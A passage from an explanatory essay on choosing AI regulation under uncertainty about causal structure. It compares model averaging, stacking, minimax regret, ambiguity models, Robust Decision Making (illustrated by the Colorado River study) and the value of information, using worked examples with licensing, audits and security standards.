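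This minimum doesn't hold for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a job-training programme costs 1 and brings a benefit of 10 if training improves employment, which has a probability of 0.6, and no benefit otherwise. Averaging gives an expected net benefit of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the agency should run the programme. Selection leads to the same decision, so averaging gains nothing, although the formula gives a minimum gain of 1 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The three conditions are a useful rule of thumb, but averaging helps only if it also changes the decision. In the AI example, it changes the decision from A to C when *p* is 0.5, but both methods lead to A when *p* is 0.6.

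Kaptein also proves that averaging is optimal in two senses. It minimises expected loss given the data, which follows almost directly from the definition because the method chooses the action with the lowest averaged loss. It also has the lowest average loss over many decision problems in which structures, parameters and data vary.

Both results require the loss to be finite and to change smoothly with the action, and the set of possible actions to be closed and bounded. The assumptions about the analyst's knowledge are more demanding. One of the two structures must be true, and the analyst's prior probabilities for the structures and their parameters must match the process that generates them. Kaptein notes that selection can do better than averaging if the structure probabilities are badly calibrated.

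### Kaptein's simulations

To test averaging, Kaptein simulated 6,400 datasets with 10, 50, 100 or 500 observations each. In each simulation, X caused Y or Y caused X with equal probability. Effects were large or small, and intervening was cheap or expensive.

Two causal discovery methods estimated the direction of the arrow. One fits a flexible curve in each direction and checks which direction leaves errors less related to the supposed cause. The other compares simple regressions in the two directions. Each method analysed 100 random resamples of a dataset, and the share of resamples that favoured "X causes Y" served as the probability of that structure.

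When the probability that X caused Y was at least 0.5, the selection rule took the action that would be best if X caused Y. Otherwise, it did nothing. The averaging rule always took that action multiplied by the probability. The table shows how much lower the average loss was with averaging than with selection. Across all simulations, the difference was 0.103.

| Simulations | Flexible-curve method | Regression method |
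|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Cheap interventions | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| Expensive interventions | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Large effects | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small effects | 0.137 | 0.023 |

The advantage was greatest with small samples, where the direction of the arrow was most uncertain, as the first condition predicts. The evidence for the second condition is mixed because effect size made little difference with the flexible-curve method.

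The scoring, however, favours averaging for a reason unrelated to structural uncertainty. If *E* is the effect of X on Y and λ sets the penalty for intervening, Kaptein's loss for an action *a* is ½(*E* − *a*)² + λ*a*². The best action is *E*/(1 + 2λ), which is smaller than *E* because of the penalty. But the simulations score each action by its distance from this already reduced target and then add the penalty again. A rule that acts too cautiously can therefore score better than one that takes the best action.

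Suppose X really does cause Y, λ is 0.9 and the best action is 1. If the estimated probability that X causes Y is 0.6, selection takes the action 1 and averaging takes 0.6. The scores are

$$\text{Selection: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1)^2 + 0.9 \times 1^2 = 0.90$$

$$\text{Averaging: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 1)^2 + 0.9 \times 0.6^2 = 0.40$$

Averaging does much better than selection, even though selection found the right structure and action. With the original loss function, selection would win, 2.52 to 2.74. Some of the 0.103 probably reflects a real benefit from hedging, but the published results don't show how much.

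The simulations also leave out yes-or-no treatments, the kind of decision a government usually faces. Kaptein gives a loss function for them but doesn't simulate it, because no method estimates the direction of the arrow well when X has only two values.

### Averaging losses and averaging actions

Kaptein's formal rule averages losses, but the simulations average actions. Kaptein's discussion of a job-training programme also averages actions, giving a weight of 0.6 to the policy that is best under one structure and 0.4 to the policy that is best under the other. The two methods lead to the same action in the simulations because the loss there rises with the square of the error. With other loss functions, they can lead to very different actions.

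The training programme that costs 1 brings a benefit of 10 with probability 0.6, so running it at full size has an expected net benefit of 5. Averaging the actions means running it at 60% of full size, which reduces the expected net benefit to 3 if costs and benefits are proportional to size. Averaging the losses leads to the full programme, because each additional place is expected to be worth more than it costs.

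One of Kaptein's examples is mistaken for this reason. In it, an action causes no loss if its effect is large in either direction and a heavy loss if its effect is close to zero. The two structures are about equally likely and imply effects of opposite sign. Kaptein warns that averaging may lead to an action near zero, which causes a heavy loss under both structures. This can happen only if the analyst averages actions, say +1 and −1, because averaging losses would show that zero is the worst choice available.

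Averaging actions doesn't even make sense for the options in the AI example, because no policy consists of half a licensing law, three-tenths of an audit requirement and a fifth of a security standard. A government could pass a weaker licensing law, but that would be a new option with its own row in the loss table, and an analyst would have to run it through each graph to find its expected loss. Under the displacement graph, for instance, a weak law might drive away almost as many developers as a strict one.

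### When the true structure is not on the list

Averaging assumes that one of the listed structures is true. Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it isn't and nobody can write it down. Yao and colleagues consider averaging appropriate for M-closed problems and flawed for M-open ones.

Ranking AI policies is almost certainly an M-open problem, meaning that the true causal structure is not among the candidates. None of the three graphs has an arrow from training and testing directly to harm, although the incidents of 2026 suggest that one is needed. Adding more graphs helps only if they contain the right variables. Kvisgaard and Pensar, for example, average over many graphs but still can't account for a hidden common cause.

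Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data usually doesn't solve the problem. With enough data, averaging gives all the weight to whichever listed model is closest to the truth. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidates are centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Averaging ends up giving all the weight to the candidate centred on 3. "Closest" here means best at predicting data like those already observed. A structure can do this well and still be wrong about what a new policy would do.

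Averaging can also put nearly all the probability on one model when two models are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two candidates that put the probability of an event at 0.2 and 0.8 when the truth may lie between them. Suppose the event is heads and the coin is fair, so that both candidates are equally wrong. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, Bayes' rule favours the 0.8 candidate by about a million to one (4¹⁰), although a fair coin gives a result at least this uneven more than a third of the time. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports similar overconfidence in well-known applications in economics and neuroscience, where one model got nearly all the probability although the models differed little on other measures of fit.

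Jewson describes a simple way to reduce this overconfidence by raising the likelihood to a power below one, so that the data count for less. In the earlier calculation, ten harmless periods under licensing raised the compute graph's weight from one-third to 52%. With a power of 0.5, they would raise it only to 43%. This keeps the weights closer to their starting values, but it can't add a missing arrow. Three other responses are meant to allow for what the list leaves out.

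### Adding "none of these" to the list

An analyst can reserve some weight for the possibility that every listed structure is wrong. Tallman and West (2022), in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis*, do this by adding a baseline model with its own prior probability. Ordinary averaging is the special case in which that probability is zero. The baseline makes deliberately vague predictions and gives more probability than the other models do to outcomes that are unlikely under those models. *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios* (2024) calls it a "safe haven" and gives it a small initial probability.

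The baseline gains weight when the other models predict poorly. Suppose it has a weight of 5% and assigns a 30% chance of harm per period under licensing, and the three graphs share the other 95% in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. If harm occurred in two consecutive periods, the baseline's weight would rise to about 40%. That would be a clear sign that the list is incomplete, but it would come only after two disasters. A baseline for an intermediate event, such as a training run moving abroad, could provide that sign earlier.

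To rank policies, the analyst also needs each option's loss under "none of these". If those losses are all equal, the order can't change. With a weight of 0.1 and a loss of 10 for everything, A, B and C score 7.75, 7.39 and 7.30. Suppose instead that under the unknown structure audits would still lower the loss to 8 but security standards would achieve nothing. B would then score 7.19 and overtake C, which stays at 7.30. Forecasters can make a vague prediction by spreading their probability widely, but nobody can say how well audits would work under a causal structure nobody has described. It is usually more informative to replace "none of these" with a specific missing mechanism, such as harm during testing, and estimate the options under that.

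### Adding a discrepancy term

A discrepancy term allows for the difference between what the models predict and what happens. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) adds two such terms to a weighted combination of forecasts: an intercept, which corrects a consistent tendency to predict too high or too low, and a random error, which widens the range of the forecast. Both can change over time. In that method, adding them is equivalent to including one more standard forecasting model, so this approach is closely related to a baseline.

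The allowance can change the ranking of policies only if it differs between them. If all the graphs underestimate harm by 2 units under every policy, the ranking stays the same. But if the graphs omit that companies will comply with security standards only on paper, C alone needs an allowance, and any allowance above 0.1 would put it behind B.

A random error with an average of zero does not change the expected losses, but it makes a small lead weak evidence that one option is better than another. Suppose the error in the difference between any two options follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Then C has only a 54% chance of really being better than B, and a 69% chance of being better than A.

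Forecasters can estimate the size of these errors from their past forecasts. Analysts of AI policy have almost no such record, so they would have to rely on expert judgment or on how similar models have performed in other fields. If they rely on experts, the same people might be judging both the models and the size of the models' errors.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights by how well the combined models predict, and doesn't require any of them to be true. It has two steps. The analyst first leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the others, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. The analyst then chooses the set of weights whose combined predictions do best. If *y*ᵢ is one of *n* observations and *y*₋ᵢ stands for all the others, the weights are those that maximise

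$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k \, P(y_i \mid y_{-i}, G_k)$$

The difference from averaging is easy to see when the truth lies between two of the graphs. Under the compute graph, licensing never moves a large run to an unregulated developer, and under the displacement graph it moves one with probability 0.5 per period. Suppose the true probability is 0.2, so the true expected loss of licensing is 4 + 20 × 0.2 = 8. In ten periods under licensing, two runs move.

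This was impossible under the compute graph, so averaging gives the displacement graph all the weight, puts the expected loss of licensing at 14, and ranks it below doing nothing. Stacking gives the displacement graph a weight of 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.5 matches the observed rate of 0.2. Its estimate of the loss is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8, which is exactly right. Even if the compute graph had allowed a 1% chance that a run would move, averaging from equal starting weights would favour the displacement graph by about 11 to 1 after the same ten periods.

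Stacking also avoids double counting, because a copy of a model adds nothing to the predictions that a combination can make. Yao and colleagues found that stacking usually predicted better than averaging when the true model was not on the list. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that with enough data stacking approaches the best Bayesian prediction in M-complete problems, where the true model is off the list but an analyst could in principle specify it. The proof doesn't cover M-open problems, although researchers have used stacking successfully on some.

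A combination of models can still be wrong. If large runs and weak practice are dangerous only together, mixing a graph that has only one of these causes with a graph that has only the other cannot represent their interaction. Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases. For AI policy, this could be a single network that includes every disputed arrow and treats the arrows' strengths as uncertain, although filling in its tables would require many more judgements.

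### The outcome data that stacking needs

Stacking needs a record of outcomes to predict. Yao and colleagues found that its weights were unstable in very small samples, and their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Even the two-variable version of the compute graph has four parameters, namely the probability of a large run with and without licensing and the probability of harm with and without a run. By that standard, it would need at least 20 periods of data, some of them under licensing.

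With less data, stacking can give absurd results. After a single harmless period under licensing, it would put all the weight on the compute graph, because that graph gave the outcome the highest probability. Licensing would then have an expected loss of 4 and a large lead. Bayes' rule would barely change weights that started equal. Yao and colleagues suggest stabilising stacking with a prior on the weights, but with so few observations the prior would largely determine the ranking.

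Even a long record collected with no policy in place would be useless for choosing between the three graphs. The chance of harm if the government does nothing is 10% under all of them, so every set of weights predicts equally well. The same is true of any two Markov equivalent graphs. Someone has to introduce licensing before stacking can give more weight to graphs that predict its effects well.

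Jackson and colleagues point out that the most serious harms have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the outcomes that would test it.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example with randomised trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task. Researchers can repeat such trials often enough to compare several models of that part, and perhaps to stack them. But the resulting weights would apply only to that part, not to disputes such as whether licensing moves training runs abroad.

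## Choosing when no weights can be defended

Stacking needs outcome data that nobody has, and the advisers' weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are guesses that other informed people would dispute. A government may therefore conclude that it can't defend any set of weights. It can still use one of several rules to choose from the loss table. Under the compute, practice and displacement graphs, the losses are 4, 9 and 14 for licensing (A), 8, 5 and 8 for audits (B), and 7, 7 and 7 for security standards (C). Taking no action has a loss of 10.

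### Dominance and worst-case loss

One option dominates another if its loss is no higher under any graph and lower under at least one. B and C both dominate no action, so doing nothing is the wrong choice whatever the weights. Licensing does not dominate no action, because it does better under two graphs but worse under the third. Dominance rules out no other option, since A, B and C each have the lowest loss under one graph.

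Dominance is the least controversial of the rules, but it depends on which structures are listed. Suppose someone adds a graph in which companies comply only on paper, and the paperwork takes staff away from real safety work, so that B and C both score 11. No option then dominates any other. Advisers who consider more structures will find dominance less often.

The worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, ranks each option by its highest loss under any causal structure. C has a worst case of 7, B of 8, no action of 10 and A of 14, so the government would choose C and would prefer no action to A (licensing).

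These four numbers are the displacement column of the loss table. The worst-case rule therefore produces the same ranking as certainty that the displacement graph is right, although the advisers consider that graph the least likely of the three. A government that adopts the rule to avoid taking sides in the causal dispute in effect sides with the most pessimistic advisers.

The rule also considers only each policy's worst case. If a new policy had losses of 1, 1 and 7.1, the government would still choose C, giving up 6 units under two graphs to save a tenth of a unit under the third. An unlikely structure also counts as much as a likely one. If the list included a graph in which incident reports teach attackers how to cause harm and C scores 20, C would fall to last place. An analyst who leaves that graph out because it is far-fetched has made a judgement about probability, which the rule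 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Maximum regret and an added option

An option's regret under a given structure is its loss minus the lowest loss of any option under that structure. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the option whose highest regret is lowest. In the loss table, the lowest losses are 4 under the compute graph, 5 under the practice graph and 7 under the displacement graph. Subtracting these from each option's losses gives the regrets below. The last column shows the result when the government also considers option D.

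| Option | Compute graph | Practice graph | Displacement graph | Maximum regret | Maximum regret with D on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| A: licensing | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B: audits | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C: security standards | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

C ranks first again. Whichever graph is right, a government that chooses C will do at most 3 units worse than it could have done.

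Regret has one clear advantage over worst-case loss. If some graph makes harm nearly certain whatever the government does, every option has the same worst case, and the worst-case rule can't distinguish between them. But every option's regret under that graph is zero, so the graph doesn't affect the choice.

The weakness is that the ranking depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the government adds option D, which puts state inspectors inside every developer with full access to its models. D nearly eliminates weak practice but gives thieves many more ways to reach the models, so its losses might be 15, 2 and 15. Its maximum regret is 11, the highest of the five, so the government won't choose it. But the lowest loss under the practice graph falls from 5 to 2, which adds 3 to every other option's regret under that graph. C's maximum regret rises from 3 to 5. B's maximum came from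 the compute graph, so it stays at 4, and B now ranks first.

Nothing about audits or security standards has changed. A and no action also swap places, with A now ahead. Defenders of the rule reply that D is relevant because it shows how much harm a government could have prevented if practice is the problem. This is reasonable to care about when the government must later explain its choice. But letting D affect the ranking also means that an audit company could get audits adopted by proposing a bad policy that nobody intends to pass. This can't happen with expected loss or worst-case loss, because an option's score under either depends only on that option's row.

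C's first place under the worst-case rule also depends on assuming that security standards drive no developers away. If they drove a few away and C scored 8.5 under the displacement graph, the worst-case rule would choose B (8 against C's 8.5). Minimax regret over the original four options would still choose C (3 against 4).

### A range of weights

Advisers who can't agree on one set of weights may agree on a range. Suppose they accept any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 for the compute graph and still split the remaining weight 3 to 2 between the other two graphs. The philosopher Isaac Levi called an option E-admissible if it has the lowest expected loss for at least one set of weights in the range.

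| Weight of the compute graph | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.20 | 6.92 | 7.00 | B |
| 0.5 | 7.50 | 7.10 | 7.00 | C |
| 0.6 | 6.80 | 7.28 | 7.00 | A |

All three options are E-admissible, so the rule eliminates only taking no action, which dominance had already ruled out. If the range were 0.45 to 0.55, only C would remain, because both points where the best option changes lie outside it. The rule is therefore useful only when the advisers already agree fairly closely, and even the narrower range keeps the 3 to 2 ratio fixed.

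E-admissibility can also eliminate a good compromise. Suppose C scored 7.2 under every graph. At each weight in the wider range, either A or B would do better, so C would be the only option that is not E-admissible. Yet C's expected loss would exceed the best option's by at most 0.4, compared with up to 0.48 for B and 1.28 for A. A government worried about having the wrong weights could reasonably want C.

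Another way to use a range of weights is to rank options by their highest expected loss across the range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its best-known defence in 1989. In the original example, the highest expected losses are 8.20 for A, 7.28 for B and 7.00 for C. The rule always gives an answer, and a graph can't determine the ranking unless the advisers consider it at least somewhat likely. If they accept every possible set of weights, the rule becomes the worst-case rule.

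### Smooth ambiguity

In 2005, the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model that lies between averaging and the worst case. It keeps a weight for each structure but penalises options whose expected loss differs between structures. Their version uses utilities. Rewritten for losses, the score of an option is

$$V(a) = \sum_k w_k \, f\big(EL_k(a)\big)$$

where the weights and expected losses are those used in model averaging, and *f* is an increasing function. If *f* is a straight line, the ranking is the same as with ordinary averaging. If *f* curves upward, high losses count for more than their share. The economists call the uncertainty about which structure is right ambiguity, and the curvature of *f* expresses how strongly the decision-maker dislikes it.

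A simple choice is to raise each loss to a power *r*, average the results, and take the *r*th root to get back to units of loss. With weights of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16, A comes first under ordinary averaging:

| Power *r* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary averaging) | 6.80 | 7.28 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 7.77 | 7.39 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 11.68 | 7.79 | 7.00 |
| No limit (worst case) | 14.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

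A loses first place once *r* exceeds about 1.2, so even a mild dislike of ambiguity is enough to change the decision.

Suppose a policy has an expected loss of 4 if one theory is right and 14 if another is, and the two theories are equally likely. To choose *r*, an analyst can ask the minister what known loss would be just as bad. A minister who answers 9, the average, does not dislike ambiguity. An answer of 10.3 corresponds to *r* = 2.

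The model still needs weights and a value for *r*, so a government that refuses to give any weights can't use it. Using it can also mean accepting a higher chance of harm. A minister with *r* = 2 would prefer a policy that leaves a known 10% chance of harm to one that leaves 4% or 14% with equal probability, although the second leaves a 9% chance overall and the harm would be just as bad for its victims either way. The best defence of this preference is that the weights are unreliable, so it makes sense to choose an option that depends on them less. That is a good reason for caution, but it provides no way to calculate how much caution is appropriate.

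### Robust Decision Making

All the rules so far take the options as given. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, uses a model to find out when a policy fails and then tries to improve it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a set of methods that use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. It proceeds roughly as follows:

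1. With the people affected, list the uncertain quantities, the available policies, the measures of success, and a model that connects them.
2. Run each policy through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. Mark the futures in which a policy does unacceptably badly, and look for the conditions that those futures share.
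4. Compare how the policies trade off their different failures and costs.
5. Redesign the policies to cope with those conditions, add any futures that now seem relevant, and repeat.

The third step, called scenario discovery, is what most distinguishes RDM from the other rules. For a small example, combine the chance φ that licensing works with the chance *u* that a working scheme moves a large run to an unregulated developer. A's expected loss is then

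$$\phi\,(4 + 20u) + (1 - \phi) \times 10$$

Suppose the government counts any expected loss above 8 as a failure, and the analyst tries values spread evenly from 0 to 1 for φ and from 0 to 0.5 for *u*. Licensing fails in 82% of the combinations. It always fails if *u* is above 0.2, and this condition covers 73% of the failures. It also always fails if φ is below 1/3, and the two conditions together cover 89% of the failures.

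With only two quantities, simple algebra gives the same answer. Real studies may have dozens of quantities and a model too complicated for algebra, so analysts use search programs. A common one, the Patient Rule Induction Method, repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one quantity, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures. The analyst then checks how many of the failures fall in the remaining region, and how many of the futures in that region are failures. A description short enough to discuss usually misses some failures.

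The analyst can use this description to redesign the policy. In RDM, making it more expensive for developers to move, which lowers *u*, is a shaping action. Security measures that limit the harm from runs that move anyway would be a hedging action. Each change creates a new policy with its own costs and side effects, so the analyst has to run it through the futures again.

RDM can also keep different kinds of harm separate. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes it as an analysis with many scenarios and many objectives. A government therefore doesn't have to decide at the start how many deaths equal a given loss of political freedom. It still has to make that trade-off when it chooses between a policy that is better on one measure and one that is better on the other.

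### The Colorado River study

One of the largest official applications of RDM was a study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in the American Southwest. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, began the study with seven states in 2010 and published it in 2012. RAND first tested whether RDM would suit the problem, and the Bureau then used RDM to structure the analysis.

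The uncertain quantities included future river flow. Some flow sequences were based on historical records and tree rings or similar evidence, and others on climate models. Combining these sequences with six demand scenarios and two for reservoir operation gave 23,508 futures. The Bureau's existing planning model, which included 12 reservoirs, simulated each future in monthly steps to 2060. The analysts concentrated on two goals. One was to deliver at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year, averaged over ten years, from the upper to the lower part of the basin (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The other was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

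Under existing management, both goals failed in many futures. The search for common conditions found two that together described the failures in the lower basin: a long-run average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought with average flow below 13 million. The historical record already included conditions like these, so the states couldn't dismiss them as a product of climate models.

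The states and the Bureau then tested four portfolios of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation. One portfolio favoured reliable supply, one favoured the environment, one combined all the measures in those two, and one included only the measures they shared. The policies were revised over time, because the model added the next measure on a portfolio's priority list whenever reservoir levels or river flow fell below set values. In futures with declining supply, the reliability and all-inclusive portfolios left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio left the lake critically low in more years but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

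No portfolio was best in every respect. In a 2015 follow-up study, Bloom measured regret as the extra water needed to hold Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping current management did badly in dry futures, as did building everything at once in wet ones. Strategies that responded to conditions were more balanced, but they still built too little in some of the driest futures and too much in some of the wettest.

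The basin's managers went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret, which shows that a federal agency and seven states with competing claims to the same water could use the method to reach some practical decisions. Nobody compared those decisions with the ones averaging would have produced, so it is unknown whether they were better. The Bureau also had advantages that AI regulators lack. It already had a simulation model and long records of the river's flow, and the river does not react to new regulations.

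### Applications to AI policy

Researchers published several proposals to use RDM for AI policy in 2025 and 2026, but no completed application seems to have appeared. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* (2026) proposes building an open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of futures for think tanks to test their plans against. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal also warns that if several think tanks adapt the same model, they may all fail in the same way.

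*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for choosing which emergency capabilities governments should build. Its two criteria are value across many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. When a capability does well on one and badly on the other, someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends a related approach, using forecasts to structure a set of scenarios instead of optimising for the most likely one.

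The closest thing to an application is *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Seven of the think tank's staff judged more than forty policy options against five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own development. They kept twenty that seemed valuable across the scenarios, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and deploying AI to defend critical infrastructure.

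This was a structured exercise in expert judgement, as CFG acknowledges, with no quantitative model. The robustness assessments are verbal, so nobody can calculate regret from them. A unified European capital market, for instance, is "critical" in two scenarios and "valuable" but less urgent in another. Five scenarios are also too few to show where a policy fails, beyond the conditions they already describe.

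The selection also excluded options very valuable in one scenario but not in the others. In the invented example, the same approach would probably drop licensing before anyone asked whether it could be redesigned. Under RDM, such an option would be a candidate for hedging.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used much more computation but for a different purpose. They took three harms from generative AI in the media, including political manipulation, for which members of the public had suggested 31 actions. Any combination of the 31 is a possible policy, which gives more than two billion. A search program tried combinations, and a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if each combination were in force. A model trained to match the public's ratings then scored how severe and widespread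 the harm still was. The total score for a combination was

$$\alpha \times \text{reduction in perceived harm} - \beta \times \text{cost} + \gamma \times \text{public support}$$

With equal weights on the three parts, the program selected only a few cheap and popular actions. With priority on reducing harm, it selected many different ones. Policymakers can therefore see how much the choice depends on their values. But Barnett and colleagues searched billions of policies using only three stories per harm, whereas RDM typically tests a few policies in thousands of futures. Their weights apply to values rather than causal structures, and the language model determines each policy's causal effect when it writes the story. They say that they measure perceived harm and that their results should only guide further evaluation.

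RAND has also used games with human players to study advanced AI. Girven reports that the team ran 52 sessions based on nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Such games can reveal responses that no modeller would have thought of, which helps in drawing the causal graph. But each session takes two hours, so games can't cover thousands of futures.

### The Bayesian objection

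Many Bayesians think that refusing to give weights only hides them. Someone has to choose which structures and scenarios to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

The licensing calculation shows how ranges can act as weights too. Licensing failed in 82% of combinations when *u* went up to 0.5. If the analyst had stopped at 0.25, it would have failed in only 64%. A minister who sees "fails in 82% of futures" will probably mistake the figure for a probability of failure. Counting futures gives each one equal weight, and the analyst chose those weights by choosing the range and the spacing.

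The final choice also implies a limit on the weights. Choosing C over A is consistent with minimising expected loss only if the compute graph's weight is below about 0.57, with the rest split 3 to 2 as usual. A minister who chooses C while privately thinking that the compute graph is 80% likely expects C to cause more harm than A. Bayesians argue that stating the weight openly is better because others can then challenge it.

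Defenders of RDM can accept most of this and reply that a search makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Before the search, the advisers might argue about dozens of quantities. Afterwards, they know that the choice between a working licensing scheme and security standards depends on whether *u* is above 0.15. An adviser who thinks *u* is about 0.2 and another who thinks it is about 0.4 both prefer C, and neither has to provide a precise probability distribution.

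Bloom's study of the Colorado used probabilities this way, at the end. If severely declining supply were around 30% likely, the measures in the original study would probably be insufficient, and the basin would need more drastic ones such as new pricing and water markets. The states could then discuss whether the probability was above or below 30%, which is much easier than choosing a complete set of weights at the start. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further and argues that using several models and involving the public in the analysis could repair communication between experts, decision-makers and citizens.

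This reply works well, but only for assumptions included in the model. A search over φ and *u* would never reveal that testing an AI model before release can itself cause harm, because neither quantity represents that harm. And if one adviser puts *u* at 0.1 and another at 0.3, the search identifies their disagreement but can't resolve it. The government must then gather evidence about *u*, redesign the policy so that *u* matters less, or go back to weights or one of the other rules.

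In practice, the two approaches overlap, because a Bayesian can also vary the weights and report where the ranking changes, which exposes many of the same assumptions. The main practical advantage of robust decision making (RDM) is that it includes a search for ways to improve a policy that fails. Averaging's advantage is that it still produces a choice when the advisers disagree about which side of the threshold they are on.

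## What it is worth to learn before choosing

When advisers can't agree which side of a threshold they are on, a government can try to learn more before it chooses. The value of information is how much learning more would reduce the government's expected loss. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the compute, practice and displacement graphs, the best choice today is security standards (C), with an expected loss of 7.0.

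### Perfect and partial information

Suppose the government could learn which graph is right before choosing. It would pick licensing (A) under the compute graph, audits (B) under the practice graph and C under the displacement graph. It doesn't yet know which answer it will get, so its expected loss beforehand is

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 7 = 4.9$$

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between 7.0 and 4.9, or 2.1 units. In general,

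$$EVPI = \min_a \sum_k w_k\,EL_k(a) \;-\; \sum_k w_k \min_a EL_k(a)$$

The expected value of learning for certain which graph is right equals the expected regret of choosing C today. C's regrets under the three graphs are 3, 2 and 0, and their weighted average is 2.1. No study of which graph is right can be worth more than that.

Most research answers a narrower question. Suppose the government learns only whether the displacement graph is right. If it is, the government stays with C. If it isn't, the weights of the compute and practice graphs rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and A becomes the best option, with an expected loss of 5.875. Averaged over the two possible answers, the expected loss is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5.875 = 6.1, so learning the answer is worth 0.9. Analysts call this the expected value of partial perfect information.

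### A study that can be wrong

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study of displacement gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. It reports displacement correctly with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and wrongly with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so a report of displacement is as likely to be wrong as right. Bayes' rule gives these weights and expected losses:

| Result | Probability of result | Compute | Practice | Displacement | A | B | C |
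|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 9.94 | 7.44 | 7.00 |
| No displacement | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 6.35 | 6.94 | 7.00 |

The government would keep C after the first result and switch to A after the second. Its expected loss is 0.32 × 7.00 + 0.68 × 6.35 ≈ 6.56, so the study is worth about 0.44, roughly half as much as a certain answer.

If the study is right with probability *q*, it is worth 2.3*q* − 1.4, which is only 0.21 at 70% accuracy. At about 61% accuracy or below, the study is worth nothing, because the government wouldn't license even after a reassuring result.

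The value also depends on the weights. An adviser who gives the compute graph a weight of 0.8 and splits the rest 3 to 2 already favours A, and would value the same study at only about 0.02. People who disagree about the weights will therefore disagree about which research to fund.

### Choosing which arrow to study

Information has value only if it could change the choice. Suppose the advisers are evenly split on whether releasing model weights adds 2 units of loss under every policy. Their uncertainty is high, but learning the answer would change every policy's expected loss by the same amount, so it has no value for this decision.

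Even when two questions both matter, answering the more uncertain one can be worth less. The practice graph's weight of 0.3 is nearer to an even chance than displacement's weight, but learning whether the practice graph is right is worth 0.7, compared with 0.9 for displacement. A leads C by only 0.14 units if the practice graph is ruled out, but by 1.125 units if displacement is ruled out.

The two studies are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Once the government knows there is no displacement, learning whether the practice graph is right tells it exactly which graph is correct. Before either answer is known, adding the second study to the first is worth 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for the second study on its own. A funder who values each study separately can therefore reject two studies that would be worth funding together.

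The value of learning also depends on which options are available. If parliament would never pass a licensing law, learning about displacement would be worth only 0.1, because it could at most move the government from C to B.

### Barrett's value of research on global catastrophes

To decide whether 0.44 units justifies the cost of a study, a funder would normally need to put a dollar value on harm. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe, an event that could severely damage or destroy civilisation, run from $10 billion to infinity. In *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Barrett (2017) avoids setting a value by comparing options by how much they reduce the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is worth paying for as long as that ratio, with the cost of the research included, is higher than it would be without the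 research.

Let *c* be the cost of the best option and Δ the reduction in probability it achieves, with *b* for before the research and *a* for after. The value of the research is

$$E\left[c_b\,\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_b} - c_a\right]$$

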